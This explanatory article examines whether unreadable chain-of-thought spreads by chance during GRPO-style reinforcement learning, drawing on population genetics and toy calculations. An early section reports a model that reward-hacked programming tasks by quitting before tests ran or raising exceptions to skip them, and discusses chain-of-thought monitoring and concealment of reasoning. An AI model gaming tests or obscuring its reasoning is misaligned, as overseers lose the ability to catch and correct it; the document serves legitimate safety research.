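# Can unreadable reasoning spread by chance during reinforcement learning? Weak selection and random drift in language model training

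## What is unreadable reasoning, and how might training spread it by chance?

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. On a geometry problem, for example, a model may try one approach, abandon it, try another and check the arithmetic before stating a result. This training relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure makes its successful attempts more probable.

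After a long period of this training, the chain of thought sometimes stops making sense to people. The model may use words with no recognisable meaning, repeat a phrase for no apparent reason, or switch languages mid-sentence, and then give a clear answer. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is chance. Training strengthens whatever happened to be in the successful attempts, so some nonsense that does little harm to the answer may spread by luck, much as slightly harmful mutations can spread in small animal populations.

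### Why people want to read the reasoning

Most of the concern about unreadable reasoning is about safety. A programming agent told to make failing tests pass can repair the code or tamper with the tests, and its actions alone don't always reveal which it did. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. They studied a frontier OpenAI model during reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where it had discovered two cheats that worked almost everywhere: quitting the program before all the tests had run, and raising an exception that made the test framework skip them. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. It caught 60% of these cheats when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought.

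*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separates two conditions that must both hold for reading a model's reasoning to help. The reasoning must be causally important, meaning that it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. It must also be verifiable, meaning that the important steps are explicit enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. Fluent English can fail either condition. Unreadable text is not verifiable by a human checker, even if it is causally important.

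### What unreadable reasoning looks like

The LessWrong discussion *The Unintelligibility Is Ours Notes on Chain of Thought* includes an often-cited fragment from OpenAI's o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage from GPT-5 in which "Ear illusions." appears on its own line, shortly before the model introduces the final steps of its code. It is hard to see what either fragment contributes to the work around it.

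Models from more than one company produce unreadable reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and the model QwQ often mix nonsense phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, while Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible. The affected models became fully coherent again in their final answers, which are the part that the reward depends on.

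Unreadable reasoning contains nonsense phrases, loops, mixed languages, or words used in no sense that a reader could recover. Mixed languages are the mildest case, since someone who knows both languages may follow easily, and Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too. Odd wording alone doesn't make reasoning unreadable. Sullivan and Koller give an example from the clipped house style of Claude models, in which a merge is "owner-gated" when only owners can perform it, which a reader can work out. "Language drift" is a broader term for any movement of a model's wording away from ordinary language, whatever the cause.

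### How one training update works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result of each attempt and nobody grades the reasoning. For example, in *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on its code model, a response to a mathematics problem earns a reward of 1 if it contains exactly one tag that closes the reasoning and exactly one boxed answer, and that answer matches the reference. Otherwise it earns −1. The text before the closing tag has no direct effect on the score, whether it is good English or gibberish.

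Many developers use an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO for short, or a variant of it. It judges each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one round of it in four steps:

1. The model makes G independent attempts at one prompt. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and G is the group size.
2. The checking program gives each rollout a reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
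3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage: A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so as to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

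The last step needs a closer look, because the hypothesis depends on it. In symbols the change is Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A · ∇ log π(y | x), where θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to rollout y on prompt x. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The advantage multiplies the entire sum. Every token in the rollout therefore gets the same multiplier, whether it carried the key step of a proof or was the fourth "illusions" in a row. (In practice most versions also limit how far a single update can move any probability, and some add a KL penalty, a term that pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself.)

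If one rollout in a group of eight solves a hard problem, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. Their mean is 1/8, and their standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8) = √7/8, or about 0.33. The successful rollout has an advantage of (7/8) ÷ (√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −1/√7, or about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do. If all eight rollouts had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

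Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation. Meta's team dropped that step for CWM because it makes a problem's weight depend on its difficulty. With rewards of 0 and 1, the one success would then get 7/8 and each failure −1/8. These values are smaller, but the success still counts seven times as much as any single failure.

Suppose that the successful rollout, about three thousand tokens in, repeated one word forty times before it recovered and found the answer. Those forty tokens also get the 2.65. The procedure can't separate them from the useful tokens, because it has only one number for the whole attempt. *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, a short LessWrong post by jr, centres its explanation on the mismatch between a reward that depends only on the output and an update that applies to the entire sequence, including the reasoning.

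### How luck could enter

This crude accounting works on average. Useless tokens appear in failed rollouts about as often as in successful ones, so over enough groups the upward and downward pushes on them cancel. Useful tokens appear more often in successful rollouts, so they get a net upward push. But it may take many groups for the pushes on useless tokens to cancel.

Suppose that two of the same eight rollouts contain an unreadable stretch, that exactly one rollout succeeds, and that readability makes no difference to which one. The successful rollout has a one in four chance of being unreadable. If it is, the two unreadable rollouts have a combined advantage of 2.65 − 0.38, about 2.27, and the update makes that kind of writing more probable. If it is readable, which has a three in four chance, the unreadable pair has a combined advantage of about −0.76, and the update makes that kind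 of writing less probable. The combined advantage averages exactly zero over both cases, but each group still pushes the model towards unreadable writing or away from it, in a direction set by chance.

If each unreadable rollout is instead 5% less likely than a readable one to be the success, the average push moves from zero to about −0.03. The typical swing from one group to another is still around 1.3, more than forty times as large. Although unreadable reasoning is penalized on average in this invented example, a single group provides almost no evidence of the penalty. A real update combines many groups, which reduces the noise, but we can't tell from one example by how much.

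Noise in the estimate could build up over training because each new group comes from the updated model. If a lucky success has made unreadable stretches slightly more common, the next round starts from that higher frequency, and nothing pushes it back. Later luck, good or bad, moves the frequency up or down from there. Biologists call this accumulation of sampling accidents random drift. The forty repeated words, which spread only because they happened to appear beside good reasoning, resemble a case of genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because of its neighbours on the chromosome.

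The hypothesis is that if readability barely affects reward, the style of reasoning that survives training may depend on which rollouts happen to succeed.

### Three claims that can come apart

The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for the rest.

1. Selection against unreadable reasoning is weak. A rollout that contains some of it succeeds almost as often as a readable one.
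2. Chance therefore moves the frequency of unreadable reasoning, and can push it up even where it does slight harm.
3. This movement explains why unreadable reasoning becomes more common late in training.

Selection may not be weak, for either of two opposite reasons. Baker and colleagues give the main reason to think that training protects readable text. Models first learn from human writing, so the reasoning most useful for reaching a right answer is likely to be in human language too, and if so, reinforcement learning will strengthen it. Nonsense would then lower reward, perhaps by a lot. Alternatively, the strange tokens may help the model in some way that people can't see. In that case selection would favour them, and chance wouldn't be needed to explain their spread.

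Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR permits unlimited language drift, meaning that a series of model versions can move arbitrarily far from human language while its expected reward never falls. Training on fixed example texts, by contrast, limits the distance. The theorem doesn't give the probability that an ordinary training run will drift this way, or how much a nonsense phrase lowers the reward in an average rollout. The contributor who quoted the o3 fragment takes a similar view informally, suggesting that o3's writing changed slowly because nothing kept it humanlike.

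Chance need not matter even when selection is weak. A casino has a small edge on each bet but makes money reliably because it takes a great many bets. Similarly, a training run with enough rollouts per update would eventually remove the unreadable style if it had a 5% disadvantage, or even a 0.5% one. The importance of chance depends on how strong selection is relative to sampling noise, and population genetics has an exact measure for this comparison.

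Explaining the late rise requires the most additional assumptions, because random drift has no preferred direction. If unreadable reasoning starts out rare and is neutral or slightly harmful, chance alone should remove it from most runs and spread it in a few. A rise in nearly every run would need another cause, such as selection that weakens during training or a steady supply of new nonsense. Meta's *CWM* reports that gibberish usually lowers reward and declines at first, but can increase later, when some successful gibberish rollouts get reinforced. This fits the hypothesis, but it fits several rival hypotheses equally well, since any trait that spreads under reinforcement learning does so by appearing in successful rollouts.

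### What researchers have published so far

No published study, as of early December 2026, appears to test the three claims together. The LessWrong essay *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains of Thought* comes closest to stating the idea plainly. It lists six possible causes of strange reasoning, two of which make up most of the hypothesis. "Spandrels", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology, are useless habits that training strengthens because they occurred in successful rollouts. The essay's example is a model that stumbles and repeats a word after some good reasoning. "Natural drift" is a random walk away from human language, much as speech would change among people isolated on an island for four centuries. The other four causes are a new language that works better, filler that clears away stale context, deliberate concealment, and conflicts between learned routines. The essay presents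 all six as speculation and predicts that they will occur in combination.

Other papers model parts of this process. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection and derive an equation for how the share of wrong answers changes during training. Their equation tracks the average effect of the updates, so it leaves out the chance effects of sampling finite groups, which are the concern here. When the checker cannot separate good answers from bad, the shares in their model stay constant. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove under certain conditions that RLVR concentrates a model's probability on a single strategy for each problem. They study solution methods and the sudden loss of accuracy that can follow, but a model can settle on one method while its reasoning stays readable. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the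 standard genetic model of random drift to collections of text, without reinforcement learning.

Sullivan and Koller address this subject most directly, but they favour a different cause. They argue that language drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, and report that it arises when RLVR trains a model on tasks the original model could not do. They also found that separate runs from the same starting model, on the same data, developed different linguistic habits. Chance would produce these differences, but so would selection if several odd styles work equally well and each run settles on the first one it finds.

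Apollo Research published the newest related paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Applying the framework to unreadable reasoning could help show how much of a rise comes from selection and how much comes from chance.

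## When does chance beat selection in a finite population?

Chance largely decides a variant's fate when its advantage or disadvantage per generation is smaller than about one divided by the population size. Population geneticists worked this out for genes, but the argument requires only a population of copies, some variation among them, and a new generation formed by random draws from the old one.

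### Random drift without selection

The standard starting point is the Wright–Fisher model. *Population genetics* (2024), a set of lecture notes for physicists, presents its simplest form, in which a population always has N members and each carries one copy of a gene. Each member of the next generation copies the gene of a random member of the current one, so several may copy the same parent. If a fraction x of the population carries a variant, the number of carriers in the next generation follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability x. The variant's new frequency therefore has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/N.

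Suppose that N is 100 and one member carries a new variant that has no effect on reproduction. On average, the variant will have one copy in the next generation. But there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 100) that nobody copies it and it disappears for good. It may instead leave two or three copies, and the next round of sampling starts from that higher frequency. Crutchfield and Whalen (2010), in *Structural Drift*, compare the process to flipping a biased coin many times, estimating its bias from the results, and then flipping a new coin with the estimated bias. Eventually a round comes up all heads or all tails, and every later flip gives the same result. Geneticists call a variant's complete takeover fixation.

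The chance of fixation without selection takes almost no calculation. Exactly one of the 100 original copies will turn out to be the ancestor of the whole later population, and each has the same chance, so a neutral variant's probability of fixation equals its starting frequency. For the new variant that is 1%. Most failures happen quickly, while the rare successes take about 2N generations on average, or 200 here. (Crutchfield and Whalen give 4N, because they count individuals that carry two copies of each gene.)

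### Kimura's formula

If the variant affects reproduction, its selection coefficient, s, is its relative reproductive success minus one. In an example from *Population genetics*, one kind of beetle leaves two offspring for every three that another kind leaves, so the less fertile kind has s = 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Coefficients in nature are usually much closer to zero.

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the probability that such a variant eventually takes over. The method needs only two quantities, the mean and the variance of the change in frequency per generation. With one gene copy per individual and weak selection, these are s·x(1 − x) and x(1 − x)/N_e. The factor x(1 − x) cancels when Kimura divides one by the other, which is why the solution is so simple:

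u = (1 − exp(−2N_e s p0)) / (1 − exp(−2N_e s))

Here u is the probability of fixation, p0 is the variant's starting frequency, s is its selection coefficient, and exp is the exponential function. N_e is the effective population size, which is the size of an ideal population that would show as much random drift as the real one. It can be far smaller than the actual number of individuals, for example in a herd where a few males father most of the young. Kimura's worked case assumes two gene copies per individual, so it has a 4 where this version has a 2, but the general solution covers both. As s approaches zero, u approaches p0, the neutral result.

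For N_e = 100, the formula gives these probabilities of fixation:

| s | N_e s | Starting at 1% | Starting at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| −0.001 | −0.1 | 0.009 | 0.475 |
| −0.01 | −1 | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| −0.05 | −5 | 0.000005 | 0.007 |
| +0.05 | +5 | 0.095 | 0.993 |

A variant that reduces its carriers' offspring by 0.1% is almost as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. A 5% reduction makes fixation about two thousand times less likely than for a neutral variant, at least when the variant starts at 1% of the population. Chance also affects beneficial variants while they are rare. A variant with a 5% advantage still disappears about nine times in ten if it starts as a single copy.

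The result for s = −0.05 may be surprising, because selection has little effect in any one generation. At a frequency of 1%, it lowers the expected frequency by about 0.0005, while sampling typically moves the frequency by 0.01, twenty times as much. But over T generations, the effect of selection grows in proportion to T, while the total of the random moves grows only like √T. Drift takes on the order of N_e generations to fix or remove a variant that is already fairly common, so selection has about that long to act. Whether selection or chance dominates therefore depends on whether the magnitude of N_e times s is large or small compared with one. The large swings in the earlier example of eight rollouts don't by themselves show that chance beats selection.

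Whether a variant is nearly neutral depends on the effective population size, N_e. A variant with a 0.1% fitness disadvantage and a starting frequency of 1% has a 0.009 probability of fixation when N_e is 100, but only about a one in two billion chance when N_e is 10,000.

When selection is strong enough, chance holds a population back very little. *A finite-population bound on the selection limit* (Stillwell, 2026) bounds how far a trait that depends on many genes falls short, in a finite population, of the level it would reach if every favourable variant took over. As a fraction of that level, the expected shortfall is exponentially small once selection dominates drift at every gene. The same exponential fall appears in the right-hand column of the table, where a harmful variant's chance equals 1/(1 + exp(N_e|s|)). Stillwell's bound assumes that N_e s is much greater than one, so it doesn't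 apply to the hypothesis about unreadable reasoning, which needs N_e s to be around one or below.

### Neutral and nearly neutral evolution

For decades after Wright and Fisher, most biologists treated drift as a minor influence. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, recount how Kimura challenged this view in 1968. Genes appeared to have changed so fast that selection would have required an implausibly high number of excess deaths to drive all the changes. Kimura concluded that most of them must have been neutral.

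The neutral theory predicts that neutral variants become fixed at the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population. If each of N gene copies mutates with probability μ per generation, Nμ new variants arise each generation, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation, so the product is μ. According to *Population genetics*, Kimura compared proteins across vertebrate species and found evidence for such a steady rate.

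Tomoko Ohta, who worked with Kimura, extended the theory in a 1973 *Nature* paper, "Slightly deleterious mutant substitutions in evolution". According to *Revisiting Ohta 1973* (Sridhar, 2020), the paper added slightly harmful mutations and examined how drift interacts with weak selection. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* (2011) gives rough boundaries for what became the nearly neutral theory. Selection determines a mutation's fate when N_e|s| is far above 10, mutations behave as neutral when it is far below 1, and both selection and drift matter in between. Ohta's theory predicts that small populations will accumulate more slightly harmful changes than large ones, because random mutations are more often harmful than beneficial.

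*Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes* (2005) puts the effective population size (N_e) at 10,000 to 30,000 for humans and chimpanzees, against 450,000 to 810,000 for house mice. Selection appears to preserve the DNA around genes less strictly in hominids, and the paper suggests that their smaller N_e could be the reason. For example, by Kimura's formula for organisms with two copies of each gene, a mutation that reduces the number of offspring by 0.001% would become fixed about two-thirds as often as a neutral mutation when N_e is 20,000, but only about a billionth as often when N_e is 600,000.

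Broader comparisons give less clear results. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (2026) tested for the predicted link between N_e and a common measure of how well selection removes harmful protein changes. The link was not significant across all species together (p = 0.22), and appeared in the predicted direction only after the analysis separated sexual from asexual species (p = 0.003). Population size matters, but other differences between species can hide its effect.

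### The drift barrier

Michael Lynch applied the same reasoning to how good a trait can become. Improvements often bring diminishing returns, and once the next improvement is nearly neutral, selection can no longer reliably spread it. *The Population-genetic Environment* (Lynch, 2012) puts this limit at an advantage of 1/(2N_e) for organisms with two copies of each gene and 1/N_e for those with one.

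Suppose that a defect reduces its carriers' offspring by 16% and that each improvement halves the remaining loss. The first improvement recovers about 8%, the next 4%, then 2%, then 1%. If N_e is 100, improvements that recover less than 1% are nearly neutral, so refinement should stall when the loss is around 2%. If N_e is 10,000, refinement should continue until the loss is around 0.02%. Improvements beyond this barrier may still spread by chance, but changes that make the trait slightly worse will spread nearly as easily.

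The mutation rate is the best-measured case. Mutations do harm on balance, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA. Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) propose in *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate* that drift limits how accurate copying can become. If so, species with larger effective populations should make fewer errors, and over large evolutionary distances they do. De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) report in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* that mutation rates per DNA letter per generation are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled eukaryotes, whose populations are huge, than in vertebrates.

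A laboratory experiment makes it less likely that chemistry alone sets the limit. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022), populations that had lost one of their DNA repair systems, and could not regain it, quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other routes. Cells therefore seem able to be more accurate than they usually are. The evidence is weaker within animals. Their mutation rates per generation differ by up to about tenfold across very different species, and de Manuel and colleagues doubt that the drift barrier clearly explains the variation among vertebrates.

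### Why drift alone cannot produce a steady rise

Weak selection doesn't imply that slightly harmful traits should become common. If 1,000 separate populations each start with a neutral variant at 1%, about 10 will eventually consist entirely of the variant and about 990 will have none of it. The average frequency across populations is expected to stay at 1% in every generation. If the variant is slightly harmful, the average falls.

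If only drift acts on rare nonsense, it should follow the same pattern across training runs, but an observer could easily miss this. Populations that still contain the variant after 50 generations have, on average, much more of it than they started with, because this average leaves out the populations that lost it. Similarly, someone who studied only the models with conspicuously strange reasoning would see a rise in nearly all of them. Any statistical test for selection therefore has to include the runs where the strange reasoning faded.

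For a slightly harmful trait to rise consistently, something has to keep producing more of it than of the alternatives. McCandlish and Stoltzfus give the arithmetic. Suppose that a population has settled on one variant and that two kinds of replacement, j and k, can arise from it. The odds that the next replacement to take over is j and not k are

(rate at which j arises / rate at which k arises) × (fixation probability of j / fixation probability of k).

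Suppose a population of 100 has settled on a readable style, and new unreadable styles with s = −0.001 arise twenty times as often as new neutral readable ones. From the probabilities in the table, the odds that the next style to take over is unreadable are 20 × 0.009/0.01, or 18 to 1. Each unreadable style is slightly less likely to take over than a neutral readable one, but many more of them arise. If the disadvantage is 5% instead, the odds fall to about 1 to 100, even though unreadable styles still arise twenty times as often.

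A biased supply can therefore overcome selection only within a narrow range. In this example, a twentyfold bias favours unreadable styles until N_e|s| reaches about 2.3. A thousandfold bias raises that limit only to about 4.6, because fixation probabilities fall exponentially with N_e|s|, while the bias multiplies them by a constant. However many unreadable styles there are, moderate selection against them would prevent them from spreading in a large enough effective population.

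Bias in how new cases arise can also make a neutral trait more common without drift. If each readable copy turns unreadable with probability a per generation, and each unreadable copy turns back with probability b, the expected frequency of unreadable copies moves towards a/(a + b). That is about 95% when a is twenty times b, even in an infinite population. But if the trait is slightly harmful, selection in a very large population will hold its frequency near a/|s|, which is low as long as new cases arise much more slowly than selection removes them. Drift matters because it stops weak selection from keeping the trait rare, which lets the bias towards new unreadable copies push the frequency up.

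McCandlish and Stoltzfus argue that where evolution has to wait for new variants, a lasting bias in which ones arise can produce a long-term trend, even if selection drives every replacement. Biologists long resisted this idea, and Fisher argued that mutation rates are too small to prevail against selection. McCandlish and Stoltzfus reply that his reasoning assumes a population that already contains the relevant variants. They also warn that their formula strictly applies only when each new variant takes over or vanishes before the next arises. With one copy per individual, this requires 2N² times the mutation rate to be well below one. For N = 100, the mutation rate must be well below one in 20,000 copies per generation. If a model produces odd phrasing more often than that, several variants would compete at once, and the odds above would be only a rough guide.

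It is also unclear whether language models have the necessary bias. Supply depends on how often the model writes sense and nonsense, and a model that has learned from human text writes mostly sense, even though far more of the possible word sequences are nonsense. To measure the bias, we would compare how often readable reasoning becomes unreadable between one round of training and the next with how often the reverse happens. We would also need to derive separately how a round of training corresponds to a generation and what N_e would be.

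### Words as gene variants

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* applies the theory to text that models produce and then learn from. It treats each word as a gene variant and a collection of M words as the population. A simple program repeatedly measures the word frequencies, draws new words at random according to those frequencies, and replaces a fraction α of the old text with them. A word that fills k of the M positions eventually takes over the entire text with probability k/M, and otherwise disappears. The fraction α affects only how quickly this happens.

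The paper derives an effective population size of M/[2α(2 − α)] in the two-copy convention, which is M/[α(2 − α)] in the version of Kimura's formula used here. If the program replaces everything each time, N_e is M. If it replaces a quarter, N_e rises to about 2.3M, because the text that stays in place reduces the sampling noise. A slightly different rule in the paper's main text implies M/α², or 16M for the same quarter, so the exact figure depends on which rule is used. These results describe a simple word-counting model. Nobody has measured them in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and the paper doesn't claim that transformers follow the same dynamics.

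It includes an experiment on real prose, with a program that predicts each word from the two before it. After the program had replaced the whole text twelve times, 47% of Arthur Conan Doyle's distinct words survived, along with 45% of Jane Austen's and 41% of Charles Darwin's. For three-word phrases, the figures were 21%, 17% and 17%. When the program replaced only a quarter of the text each time, more than 80% of each author's vocabulary survived. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the same parallel with genetics and interprets the loss of diversity in language models that train on their own output as fixation by drift.

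In these examples, drift mostly removes rare forms, including strange ones. The Doyle and Austen project added unusual spellings to Austen's text at a rate of 0.5%. Repeated resampling reduced them and raised the share of standard spellings, but it also removed some rare legitimate words.

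## How does a training update translate into selection and population size?

The programs that resampled Austen and Doyle copied words from one version of a text into the next, so the text was the population. A training update adjusts a network's parameters instead of copying words, and the adjusted network then writes new rollouts. To apply Kimura's formula to unreadable reasoning, we first have to define a generation, then work out a selection coefficient and an effective population size from the training algorithm.

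The simplest mapping treats one update as a generation and the share of rollouts in a given style as the frequency of a variant. Differences in average reward between styles act as selection, and the finite number of rollouts causes random drift. Rad and colleagues worked out both effects for GRPO, though for correct and incorrect answers rather than readable and unreadable reasoning.

### Reward differences as selection

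A model's rollouts on one prompt tend to fall into a few recurring approaches, which Rad and colleagues call reasoning modes. They treat each mode as a variant, and the average advantage of the rollouts that use it as its fitness. Training then follows something close to the replicator equation, which describes natural selection in a population so large that chance has no effect:

rate of change of x = x · (fitness of the variant − average fitness of the population)

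With only two variants, the right-hand side becomes x(1 − x) times the difference in fitness, which has the same form as the average change in Kimura's model. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits Börgers and Sarin with a 1997 theorem that connects a simple learning rule to the replicator equation.

In GRPO, the fitness difference between correct and wrong answers depends on how well the checking program tells them apart. Rad and colleagues measure this with J, the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If a checker passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. A perfect checker has J = 1, a coin flip has J = 0, and a checker that passes wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative J. The average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is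 the share of wrong answers and η is the step size, then

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

Wrong answers therefore decline whenever J is positive, and a worse checker only slows the decline. (Limits on how far one update can move a probability have no first-order effect on this equation when the steps are small.)

The replicator equation contains the factor p(1 − p) once. GRPO has it twice because two things slow change when p is near 0 or 1. Few rollouts contain the rarer kind of answer, and the softmax, which converts a network's raw scores into probabilities, changes p only slightly when the scores change. At a frequency of 1%, the extra factor makes change about a hundred times slower. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds the same mismatch in a related model and shows that natural gradient ascent, which corrects for the softmax, gives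 the replicator equation exactly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) removes the softmax step from the update with a one-line change to the algorithm.

The best evidence that equations like this describe large training runs comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its equation follows a behaviour's log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), and is equivalent to the GRPO equation, including the squared factor. The company fitted one constant to a single completed run and then reused it. A companion equation for the reward itself predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The obvious alternative predictor, the reward the model could earn by keeping the best of several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The behaviour equation also predicted whether certain misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements made before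 reinforcement learning began.

### What happens when the checker is unreliable

Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program against tests, then randomly flipped some verdicts to set J. They used groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. Each run lasted 1,410 updates, about two passes through the problems, and they repeated each setting with five random seeds. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

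| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy after training | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The speed matches less well, since J = −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability while J = 0.3 improved it only slightly. Rad and colleagues suggest that part of the collapse came from overlong answers. The software gave zero reward to any response it cut off at 4,000 tokens, so if a failing model wrote longer answers, the effective J would fall further.

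The two runs at J = 0.3 also differ, possibly because of the division by σ. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a checker that rejects most correct programs gives very few rewards, so σ is about 0.19 and J/σ is about 1.6. With a checker that accepts most wrong programs, σ is about 0.44 and J/σ is about 0.7. The same J therefore produces more than twice as much selection in the first case, at least early in training.

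At J = 0 the rewards were coin flips, so apart from the penalty on overlong answers, there was no selection on the style of the reasoning or anything else. Any change in style would have been drift. But the experiment measured accuracy, which averages over hundreds of problems, so random gains on some problems could cancel random losses on others. To see drift directly, we would have to check whether the reasoning in the five J = 0 runs had changed in different ways.

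### Noise from a finite number of rollouts

The replicator equation describes the average effect of an update, but individual updates vary because each group contains only G rollouts. If a model uses an approach 30% of the time, a group of eight may contain no examples of it, or five. Rad and colleagues point out that this sampling error has the same form as in the Wright–Fisher model, with variance x(1 − x)/G, and add a matching random term to their equation. The term's typical size is proportional to η and to 1/√G, so quadrupling the group size halves the noise.

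The same relationship holds in biology. *Replicator equations induced by microscopic processes in nonoverlapping population playing bimatrix games* (2021) shows that the Wright–Fisher model becomes the replicator equation when the population size N is very large, because the noise shrinks as 1/√N.

Nobody tested the noise term in these experiments. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight in every run, so their results support the selection half of the model but not the drift half, which remains theoretical. Reflection AI left noise out of its equation, so a behaviour with no reward advantage stays at its starting frequency. If random drift matters in language model training, the frequency of such behaviours should change.

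### A toy calculation for unreadable reasoning

The checker does not grade readability, but we can still measure how well its verdicts separate readable rollouts from unreadable ones. If readable rollouts succeed 50% of the time and unreadable ones 49.9% of the time, the checker's J for readability is the difference between these rates, δ = 0.001, even if its J for correctness is 1.

The following calculation is an untested toy model, not a published result. A fraction x of rollouts is unreadable, and n independent rollouts contribute to each update. Every group contains both successes and failures. Let u be 1 for an unreadable rollout and 0 for a readable one, and let A be its advantage. Suppose that the update changes the frequency of the style directly:

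Δx = η · (1/n) · Σ A · (u − x)

Here η measures how strongly the frequency of unreadable reasoning responds to the advantages. In the earlier example, two of the eight rollouts were unreadable and one rollout succeeded. With η = 0.1, the frequency would rise from 25% to 27.8% if the successful rollout was unreadable, and fall to 24.1% if it was readable.

We can now find the two quantities that Kimura's method needs.

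1. Unreadable rollouts have an average advantage δ/σ below that of readable ones. The mean change per update is therefore −η(δ/σ)·x(1 − x). In Kimura's model it is s·x(1 − x), so **s = −ηδ/σ**.
2. Advantages have a variance of about one, because GRPO divides them by their standard deviation. When selection is weak, they are also almost unrelated to style. The variance of the change per update is then η²·x(1 − x)/n. In Kimura's model it is x(1 − x)/N_e, so **N_e = n/η²**.

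Multiplying them gives the quantity that decides between selection and chance:

**N_e|s| = nδ/(ησ)**

If η were 1, the effective population size would equal the number of rollouts. Smaller steps increase it, because each update changes the model only a little and the errors of many updates average out. Replacing only part of a text at a time had the same effect in the word-counting model. The effective population size has η in its denominator because smaller steps weaken selection in proportion to η but reduce the variance of the noise in proportion to η².

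With η = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the selection coefficient is −0.0002. Kimura's formula then gives these results for a style that starts at 1%:

| Rollouts per update (n) | N_e | N_e\|s\| | Probability of fixation | δ at which N_e\|s\| = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 800 | 0.16 | 0.0085 | 0.6 percentage points |
| 128 | 12,800 | 2.6 | 0.0003 | 0.04 percentage points |
| 512 | 51,200 | 10.2 | 0.0000000003 | 0.01 percentage points |

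With eight rollouts per update, the unreadable style is nearly neutral, and its chance of taking over is close to the 1% it would have with no disadvantage. With 512 rollouts, the chance is about three in ten billion. The disadvantage is the same in both cases and is far too small to notice by comparing a few hundred rollouts.

### Is the population the group or the whole batch?

A group typically has about eight rollouts, but one update usually combines many groups. In the table, n = 8 could represent a single group and n = 512 a batch of 64 such groups. The right n depends on whether a style is specific to one prompt or shared across many.

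Rad and colleagues include G in their noise term because their equations follow one prompt at a time. But all the groups in a batch change the same parameters. If a phrase like "disclaim disclaim" can turn up in geometry, programming and chemistry, then rollouts in all three subjects affect how often the model writes it. The population for a style that the model uses across prompts is therefore the whole batch. Comparing rollouts within groups only determines how the algorithm computes their advantages.

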